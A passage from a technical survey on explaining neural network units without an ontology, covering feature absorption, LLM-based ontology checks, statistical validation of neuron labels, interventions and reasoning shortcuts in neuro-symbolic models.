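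Even a sensible link may not mean "is a kind of". Grandien and colleagues deliberately include looser relations, such as a tennis racket being a specific aspect of tennis. This hardly matters to a person browsing the features, but it can lead a reasoner to false conclusions. From "a tennis racket is tennis" and "tennis is a sport", it derives that a tennis racket is a sport.

### When "rooster" switches off "bird"

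In absorption, a specific feature suppresses its general parent, as when "wheel with spokes" left "wheel" inactive. A "rooster" feature can likewise suppress "bird", which breaks the hierarchy.

Suppose that 30 of 100 bird pictures show roosters, and that the "bird" feature is active on all 70 other pictures but on only three of the roosters. The implication score for "rooster → bird" is then 0.1, far below the 0.9 needed for a link. A rule learner would find "if rooster, then not bird" with 90% confidence. The hierarchy therefore lacks a relation that the features were supposed to reveal, and any rule that uses "bird" fails on most roosters.

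Grandien and colleagues link only pairs that pass the 90% test, so the linked pairs have high implication scores by design, and the worst cases, fully absorbed pairs, never enter the hierarchy. About two thirds of TopK's features are missing from its hierarchy. Some of them may be children that suppress their parents, but we can't tell from the scores how many.

Grandien and colleagues also describe a softer form, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

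| Picture | "Rooster" | "Bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Rooster in the distance | 1 | 5 |
| Rooster in a farmyard | 3 | 3 |
| Close-up of a rooster | 6 | 1 |

If the predicate "bird" requires a strength of at least 2, it is true of the distant rooster and false of the close-up. In every kind of hierarchical autoencoder, many parent-child groups showed this negative relationship, although the average correlation was positive. The two Matryoshka versions, ArchMSAE and ActMSAE, reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption.

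It is not always a fault when a child feature activates strongly and its parent activates weakly. The researchers note that a model may identify an egg in a picture with high confidence but have less confidence that it is a chicken's egg. They suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent hierarchies could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

### Asking a language model

A language model can state that roosters are birds without looking at any features. *LLMs4OL*, a 2023 study by Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, was an early attempt to use language models to help build ontologies. Later researchers have used them to generate whole ontologies, match existing ones and check them for errors. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) reviews this work and reports that models do well on basic tasks but less well, and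 often unpredictably, on harder ones such as evaluating an ontology. A few worked examples help them decide whether one complex class contains another. Specialised tasks remain difficult, and a domain without an ontology is likely to involve such tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then ask whether a correct answer comes from a separate internal representation of what kind of thing something is. They studied the 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an open language model. Their test replaces part of the model's activations on one input with those from another. For example, the correct answer to the prompt "Amsterdam is an instance of" is "city". If the researchers replace part of the activations with those for Australia, the answer should change to "country". But if they make the same replacement while asking which country Amsterdam belongs to, the answer should still be the Netherlands.

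The score averages how often the target answer changes as intended and how often the other answer stays the same. The table gives results for the larger model. "Learned directions" are combinations of units that the researchers trained to meet both goals.

| Task | Part replaced | Target changed | Other answer kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance of | Sparse autoencoder features | 47% | 35% | 0.41 |
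| Instance of | Learned directions, one layer | 53% | 66% | 0.59 |
| Instance of | Learned directions, four layers | 59% | 74% | 0.67 |
| Subclass of | Sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 21% | 0.40 |
| Subclass of | Learned directions, one layer | 50% | 53% | 0.51 |
| Subclass of | Learned directions, four layers | 54% | 59% | 0.57 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because replacing nothing would already score about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used only prompts that the unchanged model answers correctly, so doing nothing would keep every other answer and change almost no target. The autoencoder features score below 0.5. For "subclass of", the relation that makes up a taxonomy, even the best result is only slightly above it. The researchers leave open whether the model mixes information about a thing's kind with all its other information about that thing, or the methods are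 too crude to separate the two.

For someone who only wants a taxonomy, this matters less than whether the statements are true, which an expert can check one by one. But it is still a reason to be cautious about how far correct answers generalise. Scores were often higher for classes with regular attributes, such as airports and currencies, than for broad classes such as food, materials and biological processes. All the test material also came from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org, general sources that already organise their concepts into classes.

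A true taxonomy may also fail to describe the network. "Roosters are birds" is correct even if a classifier treats roosters like barns, so each borrowed relation needs a check against the activations. A language model could also check relations found in the activations, taking over part of the expert's work in formal concept analysis. It would presumably reject "bed → pillow" and accept "rooster → bird". If it rejects a link that the activations clearly support, the link may still be informative about the network. For example, the features learned from CLIP group billiard tables with swimming pools, which no sensible taxonomy does.

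## How is an induced explanation tested?

The evidence for a rule or label induced without an ontology is how well it predicts the network's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. For example, an expert can reject a taxonomy that puts billiard tables under "pool", but only the network's behaviour can show whether the network treats billiard tables like swimming pools.

The usual tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, are fidelity, confirmation on new inputs, a statistical comparison of activations, and an intervention that changes the unit itself.

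### Fidelity needs a baseline

Fidelity is the easiest test to run because it needs no labels, but it means little without a comparison. Suppose a network accepts 90 of 100 loan applicants. The rule "accept everyone" then has a fidelity of 90% and explains nothing. A rule set with a fidelity of 93% disagrees with the network on seven applicants, only three fewer than the trivial rule. Reporting fidelity separately for accepted and rejected applicants reveals the problem, because the trivial rule scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. Fidelity is also uncertain when few inputs are tested. Agreement on 95 of 100 new inputs is compatible with a true fidelity anywhere between about 89% and 98%.

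Measuring fidelity also can't show whether the names in a rule set are correct, so they need separate tests. Swapping "bathtub" and "bed" throughout the rules, for example, changes none of their predictions.

### From concept to activation and back

In Dalal and colleagues' confirmation test, 88.7% of new crosswalk pictures activated unit 1 of the scene classifier, compared with 28.9% of the pictures found under other labels.

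Someone who reads "unit 1 is active" as "the picture contains a crosswalk" needs the reverse figure, the share of activating pictures that show a crosswalk. This depends on how common crosswalks are. If we assume that 5% of inputs show one, 1,000 pictures divide up like this:

| | Unit 1 active | Unit 1 inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| No crosswalk | 275 | 675 | 950 |
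| Total | 319 | 681 | 1,000 |

Only 44 of the 319 activating pictures show a crosswalk. As a formula,

P(crosswalk | active) = (0.05 × 0.887) / (0.05 × 0.887 + 0.95 × 0.289) ≈ 0.14

The activation is still informative, since it raises the probability of a crosswalk from 5% to about 14%. But if a rule replaces "unit 1 is active" with "contains a crosswalk", the new condition is false for about 86% of the pictures that activate the unit. The 14% depends heavily on the assumed 5% rate, and would be about 3% if one picture in a hundred showed a crosswalk and 75% if half did.

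Researchers call these two figures "precision" and "recall", but differ on which is which. Dalal's group treats the unit as a detector of crosswalks, so the 88.7% is its recall. Others treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, so the same 88.7% is precision. A reader who finds "precision 0.64" in a paper has to check which figure it refers to.

A researcher can also directly measure the reverse figure, the share of activating inputs that show the concept, without knowing how common the concept is. The researcher collects ordinary inputs, picks 100 at random from those that activate the unit, and has somebody mark which of them show the concept. If 14 do, the true share probably lies between 9% and 22%. If the researcher instead picks the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, the result applies only to those inputs.

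### Error margins

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* measures how often pictures without the concept activate the unit. It covers the same scene classifier and uses four activation cut-offs, from any activation to more than 60% of the unit's maximum.

The paper's example is a unit labelled "buffet", which 12.4% of the Google pictures without a buffet activated above 20% of its maximum. The researchers conclude that if a new picture activates the unit this strongly, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This doesn't follow, for the same reason as with the crosswalks. Suppose 1% of pictures show a buffet, and all of these pass the cut-off. Out of 1,000 pictures, 10 with a buffet and about 123 without one pass, so the label is wrong in 92% of these cases. Even with every buffet picture passing, the error would be 12.4% only if nearly half of all pictures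 showed a buffet.

The researchers then checked their error margins on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K photographs, after paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to add missing labels. For "buffet", at the 20% cut-off, 25.8% of the photographs without a buffet passed, twice the supposed maximum. They compared 33 labels at four cut-offs and report that this rate was significantly lower on ADE20K in 72 of the 132 comparisons. They ran another test to confirm the decrease, but included only the comparisons that were already significant, so it was almost certain to succeed.

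The result for groups of units is more useful. Several units had the label "skyscraper", and the researchers counted how often all the units in a group were active at once. The last column of the table estimates how often the concept is present when all of them are active, again assuming that it appears in 5% of inputs.

| Units that must all be active | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures | Share of activating pictures that show a skyscraper |
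|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 7% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 10% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 15% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Each additional unit removes a larger share of the other pictures than of the skyscrapers, which is a good reason to use rules with several conditions, even when the conditions have the same name. A stricter cut-off that requires all four units to exceed 20% of their maximum also helps, lowering the rate for other pictures to 0.9%. The paper gives no matching figure for skyscrapers, so we can't tell how many the stricter rule would miss.

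### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A label can also be too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets. In a probe set of six pictures, the unit is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Share of pictures with the concept that activate the unit | Share of activating pictures that show the concept | Overlap (IoU) |
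|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 67% | 0.67 |
| cat | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |

Only IoU, short for intersection over union, singles out "pet". It is the number of pictures that both show the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The confirmation test measures the first column, where "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get a perfect score. Researchers measure the second column when they show people the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. "Animal" scores as high as "pet" in that column.

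If unit 1 responds to roads in general, as the other results suggest, the explanation "cross_walk" is too narrow, just as "dog" is too narrow for "pet". It would still pass the confirmation test easily.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks for 18 scoring methods. They took units with their best or correct labels and marked which inputs show the labelled concept. In one check, they removed half of these marks at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other, they marked random additional inputs until the number of marks had doubled, which makes it too broad. A sensible score should drop in both checks. A method passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in experiments with vision and language models and in a calculation for ideal units that match a concept perfectly.

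The table gives the experimental results for seven of the methods.

| Score | Units whose score fell when the concept was too narrow | Units whose score fell when it was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| Share of activating inputs that show the concept | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
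| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, half of the inputs from the strongest activations | 88% | 60% |

Correlation, IoU, F1-score, cosine similarity and AUPRC (a measure made for rare classes) pass both checks. Accuracy, which is the same quantity as coverage in concept induction, fails both. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts, which also inflate coverage.

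A second experiment used units whose meaning is already known, such as the output units of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation reached 0.88 and IoU 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The share of activating inputs that have the concept reached only 0.67. The share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit reached 0.80, despite having failed a sanity check, so the confirmation test is still useful. It probably works well when the rival labels are unrelated to the correct one, but badly when one of them is a narrower version of it.

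Oikarinen and colleagues also warn about test inputs generated from the label. Nobody has recorded which of the other inputs also show the concept, so the records are incomplete, as in the first sanity check. Search engine images have the same problem.

Recent work has only partly taken this into account. Bouanani and colleagues (2026) use three scores for their contrastive labels. The first is the unit's average activation on pictures generated from the label, divided by its maximum activation on the probe set. This is a confirmation test that also measures strength. The second measures how well the unit's activation separates the generated pictures from random ones, and corresponds to the inverse AUC in the table. The third is the correlation, over real pictures, between the unit's activation and the model SigLIP's score for how well each picture matches the label. Only the third is a kind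 of score that passed both sanity checks, and it depends on SigLIP recognising the concept.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

The Mann-Whitney test gives the probability, p, that chance alone would produce a difference in activation at least as large as the one observed. With thousands of inputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the test should be paired with an effect size such as Cliff's delta, which compares every input that fits the explanation with every input that doesn't.

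With a 5% limit for p, one test in twenty passes on average when there is nothing to find. This hardly affects the crosswalk study, which tested 20 labels from concept induction. Chance alone would produce about one pass, and 19 labels passed. Most of these had a p below 0.00001, far below the limit of 0.0025 under the strictest common correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests.

The crop-image study, which tested texture descriptions of units on background patches, was much larger. Dalal and colleagues ran 48,013 tests, so they could expect about 2,400 significant results even if no description had anything to do with its unit. They found 22,332. Most of the associations are therefore real in the statistical sense, but up to 11% may be chance findings. Many of the tests used the same units and patches, which doesn't change the expected number of chance findings but makes the actual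 number harder to predict.

Their validation procedure includes no correction for the number of tests. A common one, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

where k is its position in the list and m is the number of tests. All results up to that position count as significant. With 22,332 values below 0.05, the limit could be at most 0.05 × 22,332 / 48,013, or about 0.023. The study reports counts rather than p-values, so one can't calculate how many results would drop out.

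It did require a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33 as well, and this removes many chance findings when the groups are large. When they are small, it removes none. For groups of n₁ and n₂ inputs with no real difference between them, delta varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (3 · n₁ · n₂))

A result is significant at the 5% level if delta is more than 1.645 times this value. The table shows what this implies for some group sizes. The figures are approximate, especially for the smallest group.

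| Group sizes | Smallest significant delta | Chance of meeting both requirements if there is no real difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 50 | 0.57 | 5% |
| 10 and 50 | 0.33 | 5% |
| 30 and 30 | 0.25 | 1.4% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.13 | 0.003% |

The study allowed groups of three, and with groups that small, every chance finding has a large delta. This matters most for the WeedCrop collection, where the delta requirement removed only one significant result. Chance would produce about 283 significant results in WeedCrop's 5,652 tests, so up to 17% of its validated associations may be spurious. Few chance findings probably remain in Cassava, where the requirement removed almost two thirds of the significant results.

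Delta also inherits a weakness from the confirmation test. The inverse AUC in Oikarinen and colleagues' table is the share of pairs in which the fitting input has the higher activation, with ties counted as half, and

delta = 2 × inverse AUC − 1

If a unit responds equally to all 100 pet pictures in a collection of 10,000 and to nothing else, the label "pet" has a delta of 1. A label that covers only 50 of the pets still has a delta of 0.995, because the 50 pets it misses are few compared with the 9,900 pictures that leave the unit inactive. IoU would drop from 1 to 0.5.

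### Explanations of neurons in a language model

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a label's reported score can be far from its performance on new inputs. The paper examines labels that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each label's score was the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that GPT-4 predicted from the label. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8.

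For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. A search of a large body of text also found passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether these fitted the label. On average, 64% of the fitting examples activated the neuron, and 50% of the activating examples fitted the label. The 50% figure depends partly on how many sentences of each kind the test contains. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day.

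The original scores missed labels that were too broad because each score used only ten text excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. An excerpt that mentions 2001 would reveal the mistake, but if only one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that the five random excerpts include one is about 0.5%. More generally, Oikarinen and colleagues later found that correlation passes their checks on randomly chosen inputs but fails to detect overly broad labels when half of the inputs come from the strongest activations.

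It can also be hard to decide what fits a label. More than 30% of the labels in the full collection contain the words "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella, or all Italian food. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest a formal language for explanations. Class expressions are such a language. They give "and", "or" and "not" an exact meaning, but somebody still has to decide whether a faded crossing counts as a crosswalk.

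### Changing the unit

All the tests so far are observational. They can show that a unit responds to something, but not that the network uses this response. To show that, researchers have to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes.

A classifier's score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, so switching off a unit in that layer lowers the score by the unit's activation times its weight for that class. Unit 1 had an average activation of 4.17 on crosswalk pictures. If its weight for "street" were 0.5 (an invented value), switching it off would lower the score for "street" by about 2.1. The odds of "street" relative to a class for which the unit's weight is zero would then fall to about an eighth of their previous value. If the weight for "street" were close to zero, the unit could detect crosswalks perfectly and still barely affect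 the score for "street". Neither of the two evaluations in the crosswalk study changes a unit, so we don't know which case applies.

In earlier layers, a neuron's effect passes through further units, so measuring it requires running the network. Huang and colleagues did this by swapping activations between two inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built such tasks for concepts including numbers, verbs and locations, and swapped the activations of whole groups of neurons, which they chose in three ways.

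Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones on most tasks, and did better only for numbers. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had a far stronger effect. In the first layer, exchanging the top 20% of these produced about 80% of the effect of exchanging the whole layer. This comparison makes the result convincing because it shows that the exchanges can work when they involve the right neurons. No single neuron changed the model's answers in the expected way on any task.

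Repeating the experiment with current models instead of GPT-2 XL and the first version of GPT-4 might produce better labels. But a better explainer wouldn't change the lack of single-neuron effects, which has more to do with how networks spread information over many units. A failed intervention also doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because other units may carry the same information and make up for the loss. This is a reason to switch off groups of units as well as single ones.

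If switching off unit 1 changes the network's prediction from "street" to another class, the network depends on unit 1, but the unit's label may still be wrong. The effect supports the label "crosswalk" only if it is large on pictures with crosswalks and small on similar pictures without them.

### Which pictures went into the test?

All of these results depend on the probe set, the inputs that researchers feed to the network. Dalal and colleagues, citing Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), note that concept-based explanations can change with the probe set and the available vocabulary. The two picture collections in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* show how large the effect can be. For pictures that don't contain the concept, the table gives the share that activate the unit or units.

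| Label | Cut-off | Google pictures | ADE20K photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross_walk | above 20% of maximum | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| cross_walk | above 40% of maximum | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| building and dome | any activation | 78.2% | 26.2% |
| central_reservation | any activation | 85.0% | 44.9% |

The crosswalk unit looks more than twice as selective on the Google pictures as on ADE20K at the 20% cut-off, and six times as selective at the 40% cut-off. This is probably because the Google pictures came from searches for the other labels, such as "pillow" and "teapot and saucepan", whereas ADE20K contains many ordinary streets without a crosswalk. The unit for "building and dome" looks more selective on ADE20K. Neither collection gives the true rate, because a true rate exists only for a particular use. Explaining a classifier in a car, for example, requires pictures from that car's camera.

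The probe set also affects the search for a label. The threshold for positive examples depends on a unit's highest activation, so one unusual picture with a very high activation can raise the threshold enough to exclude most of the others. If the probe set contains no crosswalks, no method that describes only the pictures in it can return "crosswalk".

### A minimum protocol

A domain without an ontology usually has few labelled inputs and little expert time available, so the test protocol has to be short. The table lists the steps that seem most necessary and the failure each one detects.

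| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Set test inputs aside before searching for an explanation | A label that fits only the examples behind it, such as "paper towels, jar" |
| Compare fidelity with always guessing the most common output, and report it for each class | Rules that look faithful because one output is very common |
| Feed the network new inputs with the concept, using the same cut-off as the rule | A unit that doesn't respond to its label |
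| Mark a random selection of the ordinary inputs that activate the unit | A name that is usually wrong when the unit is active |
| Score one broader and one narrower label as well, using IoU or correlation | "Crosswalk" for a unit that responds to roads |
| Include near misses, such as a cat without a carton | A label for something that merely occurs alongside the real concept |
| Report effect sizes and group sizes, and correct for the number of tests | Chance findings, especially from very small groups |
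| Repeat the test on inputs from the intended use | Results that hold for only one picture collection |
| Switch the unit off, and compare the effect with that of randomly chosen units | A unit that responds to the concept but has no influence on the output |

Corrections, effect sizes, fidelity baselines and interventions need computing time but no labels, so they don't require an expert. If an expert has an hour for a unit, the best use of it is probably to check whether the name fits each of 100 randomly chosen activating inputs. This shows how often the name is right when the unit is active, and the inputs it doesn't fit often suggest a better name.

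## Why can an explanation that passes its tests still mislead?

An expert who has checked a name on 100 inputs knows how often it fits, but other names and other rules may fit just as well. Suppose a network receives pictures of two handwritten digits and outputs whether their sum is odd. One explanation is that it recognises both digits, adds them and checks whether the sum is odd. Another is that it only tells odd digits from even ones, and outputs "odd" when exactly one digit is odd. Both explanations predict the same output for every pair of digits, so both have a fidelity of 100% and no further test of the outputs can tell them apart.

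Comparing activations might show which explanation is better. If 3 and 7 produce the same activations in a late layer, the second explanation is better. Activations in an early layer would differ in either case, because the digits have different strokes, so the answer also depends on which layer is examined.

Limited data cause a more ordinary kind of ambiguity. If every bed in the probe set has a pillow, "bedroom if there is a bed" and "bedroom if there is a pillow" have the same fidelity. A picture of a bed without a pillow could distinguish them, but only if someone thinks to include one. Background knowledge can exclude some candidates in advance. Without it, a preference for short expressions often decides between them, and which expression is shortest depends on the words available. For example, the second explanation of the sum is very short if there is a word for "odd digit", but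 long if there are only names for the ten digits.

### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in neuro-symbolic models, where a network recognises concepts and a layer of logical rules turns them into an output. Developers build these models to be interpretable instead of explaining them afterwards, but the same problem arises wherever correct outputs serve as evidence for correct concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for a model that gets its outputs right with the wrong concepts.

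Their main example is a car that has to decide from dashcam pictures whether to stop. The rule is fixed:

stop ↔ pedestrian ∨ red light

(The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and ∨ means "or".) During training, the network receives the correct action for each picture but no labels for pedestrians or lights. Suppose it learns the two concepts the wrong way round.

| What is in the picture | Correct action | Concepts the swapped model detects | Its action |
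|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Both | Stop |

The swapped model acts correctly in every row, so more pictures of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, even if they cover every combination. But its explanations are wrong. When somebody steps into the road, the car stops, and the explanation is that the light is red.

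The swap is one of many shortcuts. We can count them by listing, for each true combination, the detected combinations that lead to the correct action. Only one combination leads to "go", so the model must detect it correctly. Three lead to "stop", so when any of these is true, the model can detect any of the three and still act correctly. If the network is flexible enough to learn any such assignment, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of always acting correctly. One of them detects every combination correctly, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

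In general, an output that follows from M combinations multiplies the count by Mᴹ. For the rule "exactly one of two bits is 1", each output follows from two combinations, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 possibilities, 15 of which are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues show that only one of these shortcuts remains if the same network has to read each bit separately. It reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. A rule with a different output for every combination, such as "twice the first bit plus the second", has no shortcuts.

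### What exposes the swap?

Concept labels are the most direct evidence, but they reveal the swap only on pictures that contain one of the two concepts without the other, such as a pedestrian but no red light. The next table gives the same count for the driving example.

| Extra evidence | Ways of satisfying it that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Labels for pictures with only a pedestrian | 9 |
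| Labels for pictures with only a pedestrian or only a red light | 3 |
| Labels for all three "stop" combinations | 1 |
| A second task: in an emergency, go unless there is a pedestrian | 4 |

Marconato and colleagues point out that excluding every shortcut may require labels for all combinations of concepts, which grow exponentially with the number of concepts. Language and vision models could supply labels cheaply, but they sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

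The second task helps because it treats red lights and pedestrians differently. In an emergency, an ambulance may cross a red light but may not drive into a pedestrian. The swapped model would drive into the pedestrian, so training on both tasks rules it out. The four remaining models all recognise pedestrians correctly, but three of them make mistakes about the red light when a pedestrian is also present. These mistakes never affect the action, but they can make an explanation wrong.

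Another option is to add the constraint that the light is never red and green at once. If the swapped model recognises green lights correctly, it violates this constraint on pictures of a pedestrian at a green light, because it detects red and green together. This works only if the data contain such pictures and the original rules omit a true constraint. Some tasks have no missing constraint to add. For the task of adding two digits, the rules of addition are already complete.

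Training several models and comparing their concepts can also reveal shortcuts, without any labels. One model might treat red lights as pedestrians while another does the reverse, and both might agree on green lights. If the models disagree about a concept, the task doesn't determine it. Even a concept they agree on may be wrong, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) had already found shortcuts difficult to deal with.

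### When the rules are learned too

The car at least had the correct rule. Someone explaining a network in a domain without an ontology usually has to find both the concepts and the rules, which leaves more room for error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, analyse models that learn both. They describe such a model with two functions. The function α takes the true concepts g to the learned ones, and β takes the learned concepts to an output. The model fits the training data if

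β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination g in the data,

where β* is the correct rule.

Renaming alone is harmless. If the model uses symbol 1 for red lights and symbol 2 for pedestrians, and its rules use the symbols the same way, anyone can restore the usual names. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution that matches the true concepts and rules up to renaming and reordering. They call every other solution with perfect outputs a joint reasoning shortcut.

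There are far more possible shortcuts when the model learns the rule than when the rule is given. If the task is to tell whether the sum of digits, each from 0 to 4, is odd or even, there are 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

The researchers also prove conditions under which the problem disappears. They assume that the input always determines the true concepts and that these determine the output. They also assume that, when two combinations of concepts lead to different outputs, giving the rule layer a mixture of the two doesn't make any output more certain than the better of them does alone. Under these assumptions, if no joint shortcut always maps each true combination to the same learned combination, then every model that fits the data perfectly has the correct concepts and rules, up to renaming.

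This result is useful for designing tasks, but it is hard to apply without an ontology because we lack the list of true concepts and the rule that connects them to the output, both of which are needed to count the shortcuts.

Their experiments show how much the task matters. The table gives F1-scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The researchers matched the learned symbols to the digits as well as possible before scoring the concepts.

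| Model | Rule | Sum of two digits: outputs | Sum: concepts | Odd or even sum: outputs | Odd or even: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck model | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Self-explaining network | Learned | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Most models learned the digits well when the output was the exact sum, which provably has no joint shortcuts. When the output was only "odd" or "even", the models still predicted it well but learned poor concepts. This was true even of the model that had the correct rule. The learned rules did about as well as chance when applied to the true digits. Deep Symbolic Learning had a concept collapse of 0.80, which corresponds to using only two of the ten available symbols, as one would expect from a model that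 distinguishes only odd from even.

Such a model arguably makes no mistakes, since the task requires only parity. Problems arise when the training pictures leave out some combinations. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues withheld all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can then fit the data by coding even as 0 and odd as 1 and subtracting the second code from the first. For the missing pairs this gives −1, which is neither of the two answers. The next table shows the concept bottleneck model's scores with and without extra labels.

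| Labels for the digits | Examples of the correct rule | Output score, familiar pairs | Output score, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A model that recognized the digits correctly could still combine them with a wrong rule. With both kinds of help, the learned rule still scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when applied to the true digits, and the score varied widely between runs. Adding terms to the training objective that reward varied symbols, or symbols from which the picture can be reconstructed, did not improve the concepts or the rules. Contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered copies of a picture the same concepts and different pictures different ones, did reduce collapse.

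### Naming the symbols afterwards

Post-hoc explanation has one advantage over these models, which is that a researcher can name each symbol after seeing what it responds to and doesn't have to take the names from the rule. This works well if the network has learned the true concepts in a different order, but it fails if the network has merged them, because a symbol active for both 3 and 7 matches neither digit.

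Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, give an example in which naming afterwards seems to have worked. Their method learns a formula by choosing among alternatives. The expression

[a, b] ∧ [c, d]

stands for four formulas, and training picks one symbol from each pair of brackets. Every alternative has a weight between 0 and 1, and exactly one weight per bracket exceeds 0.5. The method computes "and" as the minimum of two values and "or" as the maximum, so rounding all the values to 0 or 1 at the end never changes a decision. With multiplication as "and", it could. Values of 0.6 and 0.7 both round to 1, but their product is 0.42, which rounds to 0.

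Bizzaro and Daniele tested the method on a visual version of tic-tac-toe. Each board is a grid of nine handwritten digits, with 0 standing for X, 1 for O and 2 for an empty cell. The only label is whether X has won. A convolutional network produces three outputs per cell, which initially have no assigned meaning. After training, they checked which output consistently responded to which digit and named the outputs X, O and B (blank). With these names, they could read the learned formula.

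The correct formula has eight parts joined by "or", one for each row, column and diagonal that X can fill. The version of the method that produces formulas of this form extracted formulas with an average F1-score of 0.99, but only 4 of the 30 training runs found the fully correct formula.

A different formula can score well because all the boards in the dataset are from finished games. If a finished board has an empty cell, somebody must have won, so "there is an empty cell and O has no line" correctly implies that X has won. The same rule would often be false for a game still in progress. This example is invented, and the 26 imperfect formulas may have gone wrong in other ways.

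A formula that misjudges some tic-tac-toe boards can still explain the model faithfully. If the extracted formula uses the model's own rounded symbols, it agrees with the trained model on every board, including those the model gets wrong, because rounding changes no decision. The score of 0.99 is not evidence that the model has learned the rules of winning.

The names X, O and B are also not equally well supported. The correct formula contains only X, so a network could merge O with the empty cell and still predict every winner. We could detect this by looking at the outputs, but not from the prediction scores.

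### Features that change with the random seed

Judging by their names, the symbols in the tic-tac-toe experiment differed between runs only in their order. Latent features from sparse autoencoders are less stable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random numbers used to start training. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latent features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features between runs.

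If a rule uses three latent features and each has an independent 30% chance of reappearing in a new run, all three will reappear in about 3% of new runs. A second researcher with the same network and data would then probably publish a different rule, and both rules might pass their tests.

Paulo and Belrose reply that the features are best seen as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the network really uses. They also found that autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than Top-K autoencoders. A feature that appears in only one run can be genuine, since another run may represent the same information with two narrower features. An intervention on that feature remains valid evidence about the network. But the absence of a feature from a rule then means very little, and it seems sensible to prefer features that recur.

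Features can also score as interpretable in a network that has learned nothing from text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied autoencoders to language models with random weights, and automated scoring rated the resulting latent features about as interpretable as those from trained networks.

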